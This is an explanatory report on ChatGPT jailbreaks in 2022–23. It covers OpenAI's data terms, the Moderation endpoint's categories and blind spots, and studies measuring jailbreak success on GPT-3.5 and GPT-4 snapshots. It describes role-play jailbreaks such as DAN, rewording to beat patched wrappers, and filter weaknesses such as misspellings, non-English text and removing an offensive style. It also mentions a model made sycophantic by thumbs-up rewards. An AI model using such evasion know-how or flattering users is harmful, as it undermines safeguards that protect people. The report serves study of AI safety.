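It is less clear whether the thumbs had played this role before. OpenAI's first statement on the incident, which a member of its forum reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how the company teaches its models in general. Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher listed in the ChatGPT launch post's acknowledgements, who took the longer account to mean that OpenAI had never before added a reward based on thumbs data. The statement and Lowe's reading could both be right if OpenAI had earlier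 used ratings mainly to choose which conversations its trainers should examine, as it did with factual errors. If Lowe is right, no version of ChatGPT from the winter of 2022–23 received a reward directly from users' thumbs. But he was interpreting OpenAI's wording and did not claim to remember how the earlier versions were trained.

The incident also doesn't prove that rewarding thumbs-up ratings would have made ChatGPT easier to jailbreak. OpenAI reported that the model flattered users, not that it had begun complying with forbidden requests. The tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users, so they were more likely to catch a weakness to jailbreaks than a tendency to flatter. The incident is relevant to 2022 because it shows that users' approval can conflict with OpenAI's rules, and that conflict is greatest in jailbreaks.

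### What users had agreed to

During ChatGPT's first months, OpenAI could use conversations for training unless the user took steps to prevent it. OpenAI had told users this by January 2023, in the answers that Penn quoted. Its *Terms of Use* (2023), dated 14 March, allowed it to use content from services other than its API to develop and improve its services, and users could opt out by filling in a form. OpenAI warned that opting out might in some cases limit how well the service handled their particular needs.

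The same terms treated feedback separately. If users offered comments or suggestions, OpenAI could use them "without restriction or compensation", and the opt-out did not mention them. It was therefore unclear whether OpenAI could use a conversation when someone who had opted out rated an answer in it, because the rating was feedback but the conversation was content. OpenAI also required users to tell it promptly about any "vulnerabilities" they discovered. It did not specify whether a jailbreak counted as one, so it was unclear whether the many thousands of people who did not report jailbreaks they had found were breaking the terms.

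TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models* that, from 1 March 2023, OpenAI would not train on data that customers sent through the API unless they opted in, and would keep the data for 30 days by default. OpenAI first offered ChatGPT's model through the API on the same day. A jailbreak typed into the website could still become a training example, but the same text sent to the March snapshot through the API would not by default. Before 1 March, the website was the only official way to use ChatGPT, so nearly all the jailbreaks that people tried in the first three months were available to OpenAI for training.

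The Italian case arose from a bug unrelated to jailbreaks, which on 20 March 2023 showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante opened an investigation and on 30 March ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the order, OpenAI had failed to inform the people whose data it collected and had no proper legal basis for using that data to train its algorithms.

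The second finding depends on European data-protection law, under which an organisation that processes personal data needs one of a fixed list of justifications. One is that the processing is necessary to fulfil a contract with the person. Another is consent, given beforehand. A third is "legitimate interest", which allows an organisation to go ahead without asking if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned, who may then object. On 11 April the Garante offered to lift its order on several conditions. OpenAI had to stop relying on the contract as its basis for training on users' data and choose either consent or legitimate interest. If it chose legitimate interest, it had to give users in Italy an easy way to object. The Garante also required a campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online to tell people about the use of their data for training (Garante, 2023).

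OpenAI chose legitimate interest as its legal basis, so it offered an opt-out. It told the Garante on 28 April that it had met the conditions due that month. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* lists among OpenAI's commitments a new form that let people in the EU opt out of having their data used for training. For everyone else, the main change was a switch in the settings. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023) reported it on 25 April, and OpenAI listed it in the release notes of 3 May. If users turned off their chat history, OpenAI would not train on conversations they started afterwards. Anyone who wanted to keep their history had to leave training on or find the form. People who wanted a jailbreak to keep working could also use the switch to easily keep it out of the training data.

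OpenAI sent the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, an impact assessment of the risks of using personal data. Its first draft was dated 24 February 2023, twelve weeks after ChatGPT's launch and after all three announced improvements for free users. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, holding that the Garante should have passed the case to the Irish regulator, which had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024. As PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) notes, the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law, so the judgment neither confirms nor refutes the Garante's findings about training.

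### Did OpenAI release ChatGPT to collect jailbreaks?

People began arguing about OpenAI's intentions almost as soon as the first jailbreaks appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, thought that OpenAI had probably believed it was trying hard at precautions, but had nobody on its team as creative at breaking things as the internet's users combined. On this view, the jailbreaks were an unplanned failure. Others replied that the jailbreaks had done no known damage and had supplied the training data needed to fix many of the weaknesses, so OpenAI might have planned to let the public find them.

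There is considerable evidence that OpenAI wanted feedback. It said in its launch post that this was one purpose of the release, and it later told the Rome court that it had wanted feedback from a diverse base of users. Its statement to the court served its interests in a lawsuit, but it matches what the company published on launch day.

But wanting feedback is broader than wanting jailbreaks, and OpenAI's requests in November put harms in non-adversarial use first. Heaven also reported that the team did not prepare differently for this release because it considered the standard set for earlier models sufficient. If OpenAI had expected a mass attack by the public and meant to learn from it, it would probably have asked for the results.

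Those who saw a plan also pointed out that ChatGPT sometimes marked a request as a possible violation and answered it anyway, with a feedback button nearby. To them, this suggested that OpenAI cared more about gathering information than about preventing every bad answer. But the filter could also flag harmless text, so blocking every flagged request would have angered many innocent users. The same people cited how quickly OpenAI had trained on the jailbreaks. That is weak evidence of a plan, because a company taken by surprise would have had just as much reason to do so.

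OpenAI most likely wanted to learn from its users, underestimated how many would try jailbreaks, and treated the results as training data once they did.

Yudkowsky had suggested a way for a company to prove that it had foreseen an attack. For each jailbreak it already knew before the launch, OpenAI could have published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that does not reveal the text itself. If users later found the same jailbreak, OpenAI could have released its own copy for anyone to check against the hash. Without such hashes, outsiders have to trust the staff's claim that the jailbreaks had not surprised them.

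## What did the Moderation endpoint do?

To train on jailbreaks, OpenAI first had to find them in its users' conversations. For GPT-4, it searched those conversations partly with the Moderation endpoint, or Moderation API, the classifier that also filtered ChatGPT's conversations. OpenAI had opened the endpoint to developers on 10 August 2022, sixteen weeks before it released ChatGPT. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presented it as a free way for developers to check the text that OpenAI's models generated for their products, and did not mention jailbreaks.

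OpenAI later used the classifier to warn users or block text in ChatGPT, to sort real prompts for GPT-4's training, and to measure whether new models produced less unwanted content. How well it worked for each purpose depended on what OpenAI had trained it to recognise.

### What the classifier looked for

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides unwanted content into five categories. Three of these categories have a severe form with a separate score.

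| Category | What counts as unwanted | Severe form, scored separately | What labellers should accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Erotic content; sexual acts that could be illegal in real life | Sexual content involving minors | Medical and educational text |
| Hateful | Derogatory stereotypes; support for hateful statements | Threats or calls for violence against a group | Neutral mentions of a group; hateful remarks quoted for comment |
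| Violence | Threats; support for violence | Extremely graphic violence | Neutral depictions in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic descriptions; support for self-harm | None | Not specified |
| Harassment | Text that could torment or annoy real people | None | Not specified |

The classifier is a small GPT model. Markov and colleagues replaced its last layer with eight small networks, one for each score, because this reduced interference between the categories. The harassment score was not ready for release, so the public endpoint began with the other seven.

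None of these categories covers advice on committing a crime, though OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse requests for it. An explanation of how to write malware need not contain any hatred, sex, violence or self-harm, so it could score close to zero in every category. The filter in ChatGPT may have covered more than the public endpoint did, because OpenAI wrote in March 2023 that only "several" of its moderation classifiers were open to developers.

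### How OpenAI found rare examples

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, but unwanted content is rare in the prompts and conversations that real users send to a deployed model. In one sample, Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. Someone reading prompts at random would read about 2,500 for each one about self-harm.

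Public labelled text alone was not enough to train a good classifier. A classifier trained only on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's own traffic. The measure rewards finding unwanted text without false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. After the team added 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled samples of production traffic, the score rose to 0.621.

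To choose which samples people should label, the team used a procedure with three stages:

1. It drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information, and scored every item with the latest version of the classifier.
2. It picked a smaller set in three ways at once. Some items it took at random, so that part of the data still resembled ordinary traffic. Others had high scores and were therefore likely to be unwanted. The rest had scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain and a human label would teach it most.
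3. It combined these items and adjusted their weights to keep the selection varied. Weights rose with the square root of a group's size, so a group 100 times larger than another counted for only ten times as much.

People labelled the selected items, then the team trained a new version of the classifier on them and repeated the process. This method is called active learning because it uses the current classifier to help choose the next training examples.

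Markov and colleagues tested active learning against purely random selection. They started both from 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds, each time scoring 500,000 production samples and selecting about 2,000 to label. About 40% of the samples selected by active learning contained unwanted content, compared with 3.4% of those selected at random. The gain varied by category, from 10 times for sexual content involving minors to 22 times for hateful threats. Hateful threats still made up only 0.67% of the active selection, or about 13 in a batch of 2,000, while a random batch would usually contain one or none.

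Because unwanted content was rare, it was also hard to check the labellers' work. Someone who marked every prompt as free of self-harm would be right 99.96% of the time. To catch careless labelling that an overall accuracy figure would miss, the auditors checked twenty samples for each category: ten that labellers had marked as unwanted and ten that the classifier gave a more than 50% probability of being unwanted.

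### Why false alarms outnumber true ones

When unwanted content is rare, even an accurate classifier is wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Let p be the share of prompts that are unwanted, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless prompts that it flags by mistake. Then

share of flags that are correct = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

At a rate of 0.04%, 400 of every million prompts concern self-harm. If the classifier caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, two rates chosen for illustration, it would flag 360 self-harm prompts and 9,996 harmless ones, so only 3.5% of its flags would be correct. For even half of the flags to be correct, OpenAI would have to cut mistakes to about one harmless prompt in 2,800. It could raise the score at which the classifier flags a prompt, but the classifier would then miss more of the 400.

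The classifier's false alarms followed patterns in its training data. An early version confidently labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful. The phrase "all immigrants." was also a problem, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. Markov and colleagues added synthetic sentences that attached the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as blankets, so that the classifier would learn that neither a group's name nor an insult is hateful by itself. This raised its performance score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, before they had added any labelled production traffic. But some bias remained, as the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score and "her" its sexual content score.

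The classifier also handled misspellings poorly, including deliberate ones. Only about 5% of its training samples were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested it on those languages. Someone trying to get past the filter could have exploited either weakness.

### Warning and blocking in ChatGPT

In its launch post, OpenAI invited reports of the filter's mistakes, but it did not publish the scores that triggered a warning or a block, or say which categories led to warnings and which to blocks.

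False alarms are a good reason to prefer warnings to blocking. In the example above, blocking every flagged prompt would have stopped nearly 28 harmless requests for each one about self-harm. Blocking would have especially affected fiction, because the taxonomy counts "I will kill you" as violence, even though that sentence may be acceptable in a novel.

OpenAI's help page *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* explains that the moderation system may flag some safe text because OpenAI wants to reduce the risk of missing harmful text. Users of the Playground, OpenAI's testing site for developers, can report a mistake by clicking the thumbs-down beside the warning.

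Users tend to report the filter's false alarms rather than its misses, because a novelist whose harmless scene sets off a warning has a reason to complain, while a jailbreaker whose harmful answer gets through does not. If OpenAI had adjusted the filter from users' reports alone, the filter would have become steadily more lenient, so OpenAI had to search for the misses itself.

### Sorting prompts for GPT-4's training

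OpenAI also used the Moderation endpoint when training GPT-4 on what to refuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), most of the prompts for this training came from production traffic, used with users' consent. The endpoint, GPT-4 itself and human reviewers filtered these prompts and sorted them into content categories. GPT-4 did this "zero-shot", following written instructions without labelled examples.

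OpenAI then wrote rubrics for the categories, and GPT-4 used them to grade each answer from the model in training as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. The model earned a reward for refusing prompts known to request something harmful and for answering prompts known to be safe. A prompt sorted into the wrong group could therefore train the model to comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.

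False alarms do less damage here than in the chat window, because people can check the flagged prompts before anyone trains on them. A classifier that would block far too many people can therefore still be excellent for finding prompts to review. In the self-harm example, 3.5% of flagged prompts were real cases, compared with 0.04% of all prompts, so a reviewer who reads only flagged prompts finds real cases 87 times as often as one who reads prompts at random.

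OpenAI also used the endpoint to avoid showing disturbing text to contractors whose work was not supposed to include it. It documented these uses for GPT-4 but not for the earlier updates to the free chatbot. Agarwal did not say whether her team used the endpoint when it searched OpenAI's database.

### Measuring progress, and the risk of a shared blind spot

OpenAI also used the classifier to compare models. It gave them difficult prompts meant to elicit unsafe or sensitive answers, and counted how often the Moderation endpoint flagged their answers. The endpoint flagged GPT-4's answers much less often than those of earlier models. OpenAI reported this rate alongside a separate measure, the rate of incorrect behaviour, and stated that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

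A trigger rate is easy to measure because nobody has to read the answers, but it is ambiguous. It falls when a model refuses more often, and it would also fall if the model gave the same harmful information in milder words. OpenAI warns in its current documentation that a refusal can also be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

The greater danger is using one classifier both to choose training data and to judge the result. Suppose jailbreaks produce 1,000 harmful answers. The classifier flags 600 that are abusive or violent and misses 400 that give dangerous instructions in neutral language. OpenAI trains on the 600, and the new version gives only 60 of them but still gives all 400 of the others. The trigger rate has fallen by 90%, but harmful answers have fallen by only 54%, from 1,000 to 460. In practice the training would probably carry over to some of the 400, so the real gap might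 be smaller, but OpenAI could not measure it from the trigger rate.

Active learning does not easily remove such a blind spot. If the classifier confidently gives a harmful text a low score, the text can reach the labellers only through the random part of the selection. If one prompt in 10,000 contains that kind of text, the labellers would have to read about five random batches of 2,000 prompts, on average, to find one example. They would also need a category for it, and there was none for instructions for committing crimes.

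OpenAI had some protection against this. GPT-4 had not learned from the classifier's labelled examples in the same way, so it could catch some of what the endpoint missed. Human reviewers could catch more, and OpenAI added prompts from its red-teamers, which did not depend on the classifier. But GPT-4 also graded the answers during training, so its errors could affect both the sorting and the grading. OpenAI did not report how often these checks disagreed, which would have given some idea of how much the endpoint missed. It acknowledged that content classifiers cannot fix every problem with harmful content and can make bias worse.

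### A filter for content, not for jailbreaks

The endpoint scores a text's content but not whether the user is trying to make the model break its rules, and jailbreaks often involve harmless text. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes a student, Alex Albert, who used jailbreaks to get better imitations of Ernest Hemingway. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a basketball tournament. Both men got around ChatGPT's training, but neither result contains anything for the endpoint to flag.

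Metz also describes a role-playing jailbreak that got ChatGPT to explain lockpicking, which it refused to do when asked directly. This answer did break the rules, but instructions for using a tension wrench fit none of the 2022 categories, so a filter that checked only the content would probably have let them through.

In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues measured how much the endpoint helped against jailbreaks. They asked ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 model forbidden questions on 13 subjects, with and without 55 jailbreaks collected from online communities. They then ran the answers through the endpoint and counted an attack as stopped if the endpoint flagged the answer. The attack success rate is the share of forbidden questions the model answers when given a jailbreak. The table shows this rate before filtering and how much the endpoint reduced it.

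| Subject of the question | Average jailbreak: success rate | Reduction | Best jailbreak: success rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.603 | 0.192 | 0.987 | 0.400 |
| Hate speech | 0.587 | 0.148 | 1.000 | 0.467 |
| Malware | 0.640 | 0.049 | 1.000 | 0.193 |
| Fraud | 0.632 | 0.049 | 0.987 | 0.193 |
| Legal opinion | 0.779 | 0.088 | 1.000 | 0.707 |
| Health advice | 0.616 | 0.120 | 0.973 | 0.833 |
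| All 13 subjects | 0.685 | 0.091 | 0.994 | 0.431 |

The endpoint stopped about 13% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded with the average jailbreak, and 43% with the most effective one. Two filters from other developers did worse, lowering the average success rate by 3.0 and 1.9 percentage points. When the researchers asked the questions without a jailbreak, ChatGPT answered 41% of them, and the endpoint lowered that rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

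Shen and colleagues suggested that such classifiers are limited by their training data. In their example, ChatGPT responded to a request for hate speech by suggesting the kinds of slurs a user could write. The answer contained no explicit hate speech, but someone could act on its harmful suggestions. The researchers left a fuller investigation for later work.

OpenAI's usage policy was much broader than the endpoint's categories, which probably also explains part of the endpoint's low average. On average, it helped most with physical harm and hate speech, which resemble its categories, and least with malware and fraud, which do not. It was not built to flag many of the other questions, such as those asking for legal or financial advice.

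Against the best jailbreak, the endpoint's largest reductions were for health and legal advice, even though neither is among its categories. It probably flagged the style in which the jailbreak made ChatGPT write. Some jailbreaks in the collection demand swearing or insults in every answer, but Shen and colleagues did not examine whether this explains the flags. If it does, a user could have got the forbidden advice past the filter by removing the offensive style.

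The test only approximates conditions in the winter of 2022–23. The success rates before filtering match those that Shen and colleagues report for the snapshot of 1 March 2023. But the endpoint had 11 categories by the time they tested it, so their classifier was later than the one OpenAI described in 2022. They also ran it on every answer and blocked any it flagged, whereas ChatGPT sometimes only gave a warning.

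### Warnings, suspensions and bans

Flags could also count against a user's account. OpenAI's enforcement system combined several classifiers with fixed rules and human reviewers, who checked that the classifiers were blocking the right content. OpenAI reserved account warnings, suspensions and bans for repeated violations.

Waiting for a pattern protects most innocent users. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts at random, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, but only about a 1 in 300 chance of being flagged five or more times. Real mistakes are not random, though. A person who often writes about gay life or violent crime may set off the same false alarm repeatedly and look like a persistent offender, so human reviewers mattered most in these cases.

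An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz in April 2023 that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they used them, but would penalise those who kept violating its policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had recently shared one of Albert's posts about jailbreaks and written that OpenAI was considering paying people to find weak spots. He called "democratized red teaming" one reason for releasing the models. Users could not tell from these statements how many attempts OpenAI would accept as helpful testing before treating them as abuse.

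### What had replaced it by 2026

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a successor based on GPT-4o, which handles images as well as text. It added two categories for advice on wrongdoing, one of them for violent wrongdoing. These filled the most obvious gap in the endpoint's coverage of jailbreaks. The new model also improved on the previous one in 98% of the 40 languages tested. OpenAI shut down the last of the older text models on 27 October 2025. The current endpoint has 13 categories, none for attempted jailbreaks. ChatGPT still uses an internal version of the endpoint to warn users and block replies, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

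OpenAI now backs up such classifiers with models that are given its written policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is trained only on labelled examples, without the policy itself. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers now pick out content that may be relevant, and a larger model called Safety Reasoner checks it against the policy. OpenAI can change the policy without retraining that model. These checks have used up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, its open-weight version of this approach.

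Other safeguards check more than the content of a single message. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's answer as it is written and can stop it partway through if it is unsafe, and systems that look for suspicious patterns across several conversations. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk.

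## Did known jailbreaks stop working?

Most of the jailbreaks that users shared during 2023 had stopped working on GPT-3.5 by November of that year, although they still worked almost as well in June as in March. Shen and colleagues ran the same set of jailbreaks on three snapshots of the model. The earliest snapshot is from 1 March 2023, so the test provides little evidence about the updates of the previous winter.

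### The same jailbreaks on three snapshots

The researchers collected 1,405 jailbreaks posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on the chat service Discord and on websites for sharing prompts. Users copy and edit each other's jailbreaks, so many of the texts are similar. The researchers grouped them by similarity of wording into 131 families, eleven of which had nine or more members. They took five jailbreaks from each of these eleven: the earliest, the latest, the one most like the rest of its family, and two at random. These are the same 55 jailbreaks they used to test the Moderation endpoint.

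The researchers had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and checked the questions by hand. They then put every question to the model five times with each jailbreak, for a total of 107,250 attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the model answered the question. If the question was how to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, explaining what a botnet is counted as a failure. For comparison, they asked the same questions with no jailbreak. They also tested 129 jailbreaks drawn at random from the smaller families.

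| GPT-3.5 snapshot | No jailbreak | 55 jailbreaks from large families: average | Best of the 55 | 129 jailbreaks from small families: average | Best of the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| 13 June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| 6 November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

The averages are hard to interpret because the model answered many of the questions without a jailbreak. OpenAI's policy restricted political lobbying, for example, but the March snapshot answered 97% of the plain questions about it. When a jailbreak accompanies such a question, the answer counts as a success even though the jailbreak was unnecessary.

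In the March results, jailbreaks had the most effect on the six subjects where the model usually refused plain questions: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and violations of privacy. On these, it answered 9% of plain questions and 60% of questions with a jailbreak. On the other seven subjects, jailbreaks raised the rate only from 69% to 76%. The overall rise from 41% to 69% therefore understates how much jailbreaks weakened the model's firmest refusals. On lobbying, they lowered the success rate to 90%. In one case, the model was playing a character assigned by a jailbreak and declined to write campaign emails because this was not the character's job.

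Between March and June, the average success rate of these jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 fell by only 1.4 percentage points, and the best one still worked nearly every time. Any changes OpenAI made to the model in that period did little to stop them.

### What changed in November

On the November snapshot, 39 of the 55 jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time, including those that had worked best before. The model's response to plain questions had not changed, so adding a jailbreak now reduced the share of questions the model answered from 42% to 10%.

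The model was apparently reacting to the wrapper, the reusable text that surrounds a question, rather than to the question itself. If OpenAI had only made the model better at spotting harmful questions in disguise, the model would have kept answering the lobbying questions, with or without a jailbreak around them. To check, Shen and colleagues put harmless questions, such as a request to add one and one, inside the jailbreaks that no longer worked, and the model still refused.

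The researchers suspected that OpenAI had a safeguard it had not disclosed, possibly further training on the jailbreak texts or a separate detector in front of the model.

A simple calculation shows how much of the drop such recognition could explain. Suppose the model recognises a share w of the wrapped questions and refuses all of them, while the rest succeed as often as they did in June. Then

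success rate = (1 − w) × 0.671

For the success rate to be 0.103, w, the share of attempts the model recognised, must be about 0.85. That would be enough to explain the November result without any change in how the model judged the questions.

The protection did make the jailbreaks less successful while it lasted. Even if all of November's successes had come from the six subjects that the model usually refused, the success rate on those subjects would have been only 22%, compared with 60% in March. But the protection depended heavily on the jailbreaks' exact wording. When the researchers lightly reworded them by several automatic methods, the success rate of the best jailbreak rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and the average rose from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8%, depending on the method. At 38.8%, the same calculation gives a w of 0.42, so the model would still have recognised a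 good part of the reworded attempts.

On average, it took fewer than ten rewordings to beat the success rate of a jailbreak's original wording, though that rate was already low for the many jailbreaks that had almost stopped working. For the most effective jailbreak, which had a success rate of 0.477 as originally worded, it took between two and four.

Jailbreaks from the small families held up slightly better, with an average success rate of 16.2%. Three of the 129 still worked more than 80% of the time. Two came from Discord and one from FlowGPT, a website for sharing prompts. Jailbreaks from small families would hold up better if OpenAI had built its safeguard from the jailbreaks it saw most often, but three working examples are too few to establish that it did.

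The test also favoured the November snapshot because the collection ended in December 2023, only weeks after that snapshot came out. Users had written nearly all of the jailbreaks to beat earlier versions and had little time to adapt to the new one. The November result is good evidence that known jailbreaks had stopped working, but it does not measure how hard it was to write a new jailbreak. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later automated attack that succeeded on all 160 of its questions with GPT-3.5. The paper identifies the model only as "gpt-3.5-turbo", so it may not have been the November snapshot.

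### One jailbreak on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues tested fewer jailbreaks but included GPT-4. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, and asked them with and without the jailbreak with the most votes on a popular site that collects jailbreaks. That jailbreak is a story in which the model plays an amoral chatbot. They labelled every answer by hand.

| Model | Plain questions answered, March 2023 | Plain questions answered, June 2023 | Answered with the jailbreak, March | Answered with the jailbreak, June |
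|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |

Some of these changes might be chance. The researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on a survey of opinions, and its answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. They did not repeat the jailbreak test in this way, so these figures are only a rough guide to its noise. The fall from 100 answers to 96 on GPT-3.5 could easily be chance, but the fall from 78 to 31 on GPT-4 could not, since it is more than seven standard errors.

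The two teams used different questions and jailbreaks, and both found that GPT-3.5 hardly changed between March and June. If the versions on the ChatGPT website changed as the snapshots did, subscribers who used GPT-4 got a substantial improvement that spring and free users got almost none.

Chen and colleagues thought that OpenAI had probably given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer. They may be right, but GPT-4 had also become more reluctant to answer in general. It answered 98% of the survey's opinion questions in March and 22% in June. It had also become worse at following simple instructions about how to write an answer, such as an instruction not to say "sorry". A jailbreak is a set of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely may resist jailbreaks partly by accident. The experiment can't distinguish this from a deliberate fix. Any fix was also incomplete, because in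 June the jailbreak still raised the number of questions that GPT-4 answered from 5 to 31.

### What OpenAI's 82% figure measured

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but acknowledged that jailbreaks still existed. For every 100 such requests that GPT-3.5 answered, GPT-4 still answered 18. OpenAI chose the test prompts and gave no separate success rate for known jailbreaks. The figure also compares a new model with an older one, so it doesn't measure what the updates to GPT-3.5 had achieved.

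Outside tests from the same spring found much smaller improvements, or none. A third team, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), compared the models in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. They took 78 jailbreaks from the same collection site Chen and colleagues used and paired each one with each of 40 questions on eight subjects. They ran every pair five times on each model, 31,200 queries in total, and judged the answers by hand.

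| What the testers asked | GPT-3.5 answered | GPT-4 answered |
|---|---|---|
| 390 plain questions on 13 subjects | 41% | 44% |
| 100 plain sensitive questions | 2% | 21% |
| The 390 questions with 55 jailbreaks | 69% | 69% |
| 40 questions with 78 jailbreaks | 87% | 75% |
| The 100 sensitive questions with one jailbreak | 100% | 78% |

The last two rows show GPT-4 resisting jailbreaks better than GPT-3.5, though by much less than 82%. With the 55 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues used, the two models did equally badly. On sensitive questions asked without a jailbreak, GPT-4 did worse, which is the opposite of what OpenAI reported. These results don't refute OpenAI's figure, because the outside testers chose different questions, and a model can improve greatly on OpenAI's difficult prompts without improving on others. But the figure is a poor guide to how GPT-4 would handle a jailbreak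 found online.

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable with each other. The testers chose different subjects, and they drew the line between an answer and a refusal in different places. Liu and colleagues found that neither model ever refused questions on two of their eight subjects, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions. Without those two, the jailbreaks succeeded 83% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 66% on GPT-4. GPT-4 answered only 8 of 150 plain questions on the remaining six subjects, or 5%, so its refusals were firm until someone added a jailbreak. (The paper's text gives 87.2% as the success rate for GPT-4, but its own counts show that this is the rate for GPT-3.5.)

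### Did OpenAI ban the older versions of a jailbreak?

Liu and colleagues also offer what looks like direct evidence of patching. They tested four versions of DAN, a family of role-playing jailbreaks, 200 times each. Version 5.0 succeeded 93 times, version 7.0 succeeded 196 times, version 8.6 succeeded 197 times and version 9.0 succeeded every time. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI noticing the older versions and starting to ban them, which they say forced users to write new ones.

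The data can't show that OpenAI had stopped version 5.0. Showing that would require running it on an earlier model and finding that it worked better there. The researchers ran all four versions of the jailbreak in one experiment and didn't compare earlier and later versions of the same model. Version 5.0 may have been a weaker jailbreak from the start, which would also explain why users kept rewriting it. The dates don't help, because the paper gives 25 February 2023 as the creation date of versions 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6.

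The totals understate the gap between the versions. A quarter of the attempts concerned the two subjects that the models never refused, so even a useless jailbreak would have succeeded about 50 times. On the other 150 attempts, version 5.0 succeeded 43 times and version 9.0 succeeded every time. This difference is between two prompts, so it is not evidence that the model changed.

The result also does not prove that version 7.0 had survived months of updates. The researchers finished collecting their jailbreaks on 27 April and used the API. They did not name a snapshot, but the API was probably still serving the 1 March model at the time. If so, OpenAI had only four days after version 7.0's listed date to counter it in that model.

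### Can an update undo a fix?

Updates do not always make a model safer. In the spring of 2023, GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions asked without a jailbreak, but the number GPT-3.5 answered rose from 2 to 8. That increase is about two standard errors, so it is suggestive at most.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a later study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API model name. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They were not testing jailbreaks, but anyone relying on the first test would have been wrong within two months.

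Retraining for one purpose can have this effect on unrelated behaviour. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked them about other topics. Training on the harmful advice increased their compliance with harmful requests far more than training on correct advice did. The shift was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so a score averaged over all behaviours would have missed it.

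The same could be true of jailbreaks. The average success rate in the three-snapshot test fell at each step, but a few jailbreaks could still have become more effective. For example, if OpenAI retrained GPT-3.5 to improve its mathematics, a jailbreak that had failed in one version might have worked again in the next.

Kaplan argues that studies of this kind need a null test, in which the tester compares two samples from the same unchanged model and checks that the difference is close to zero. Kaplan also argues that testers should state how small a change they could have detected. Among earlier studies of deployed models, Chen and colleagues came closest to a null test with their repeated runs, but none of the studies stated its precision. These checks matter for the fall of 1.4 points between March and June, which may or may not be real, but hardly matter for the much larger fall of 57 points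 by November.

### What the tests can tell us about the winter

No snapshot predates OpenAI's three announced improvements for free users, but the March snapshot shows which jailbreaks still worked after them. Six of the eleven large families first appear in the collection before 1 March. Of the 55 jailbreaks, 37 succeeded more than 80% of the time on the March snapshot. Even if those 37 included all 25 jailbreaks from the five younger families, at least 12 came from the six older ones. Some of those 12 may be variants that users wrote later, but OpenAI had not blocked the basic idea behind them.

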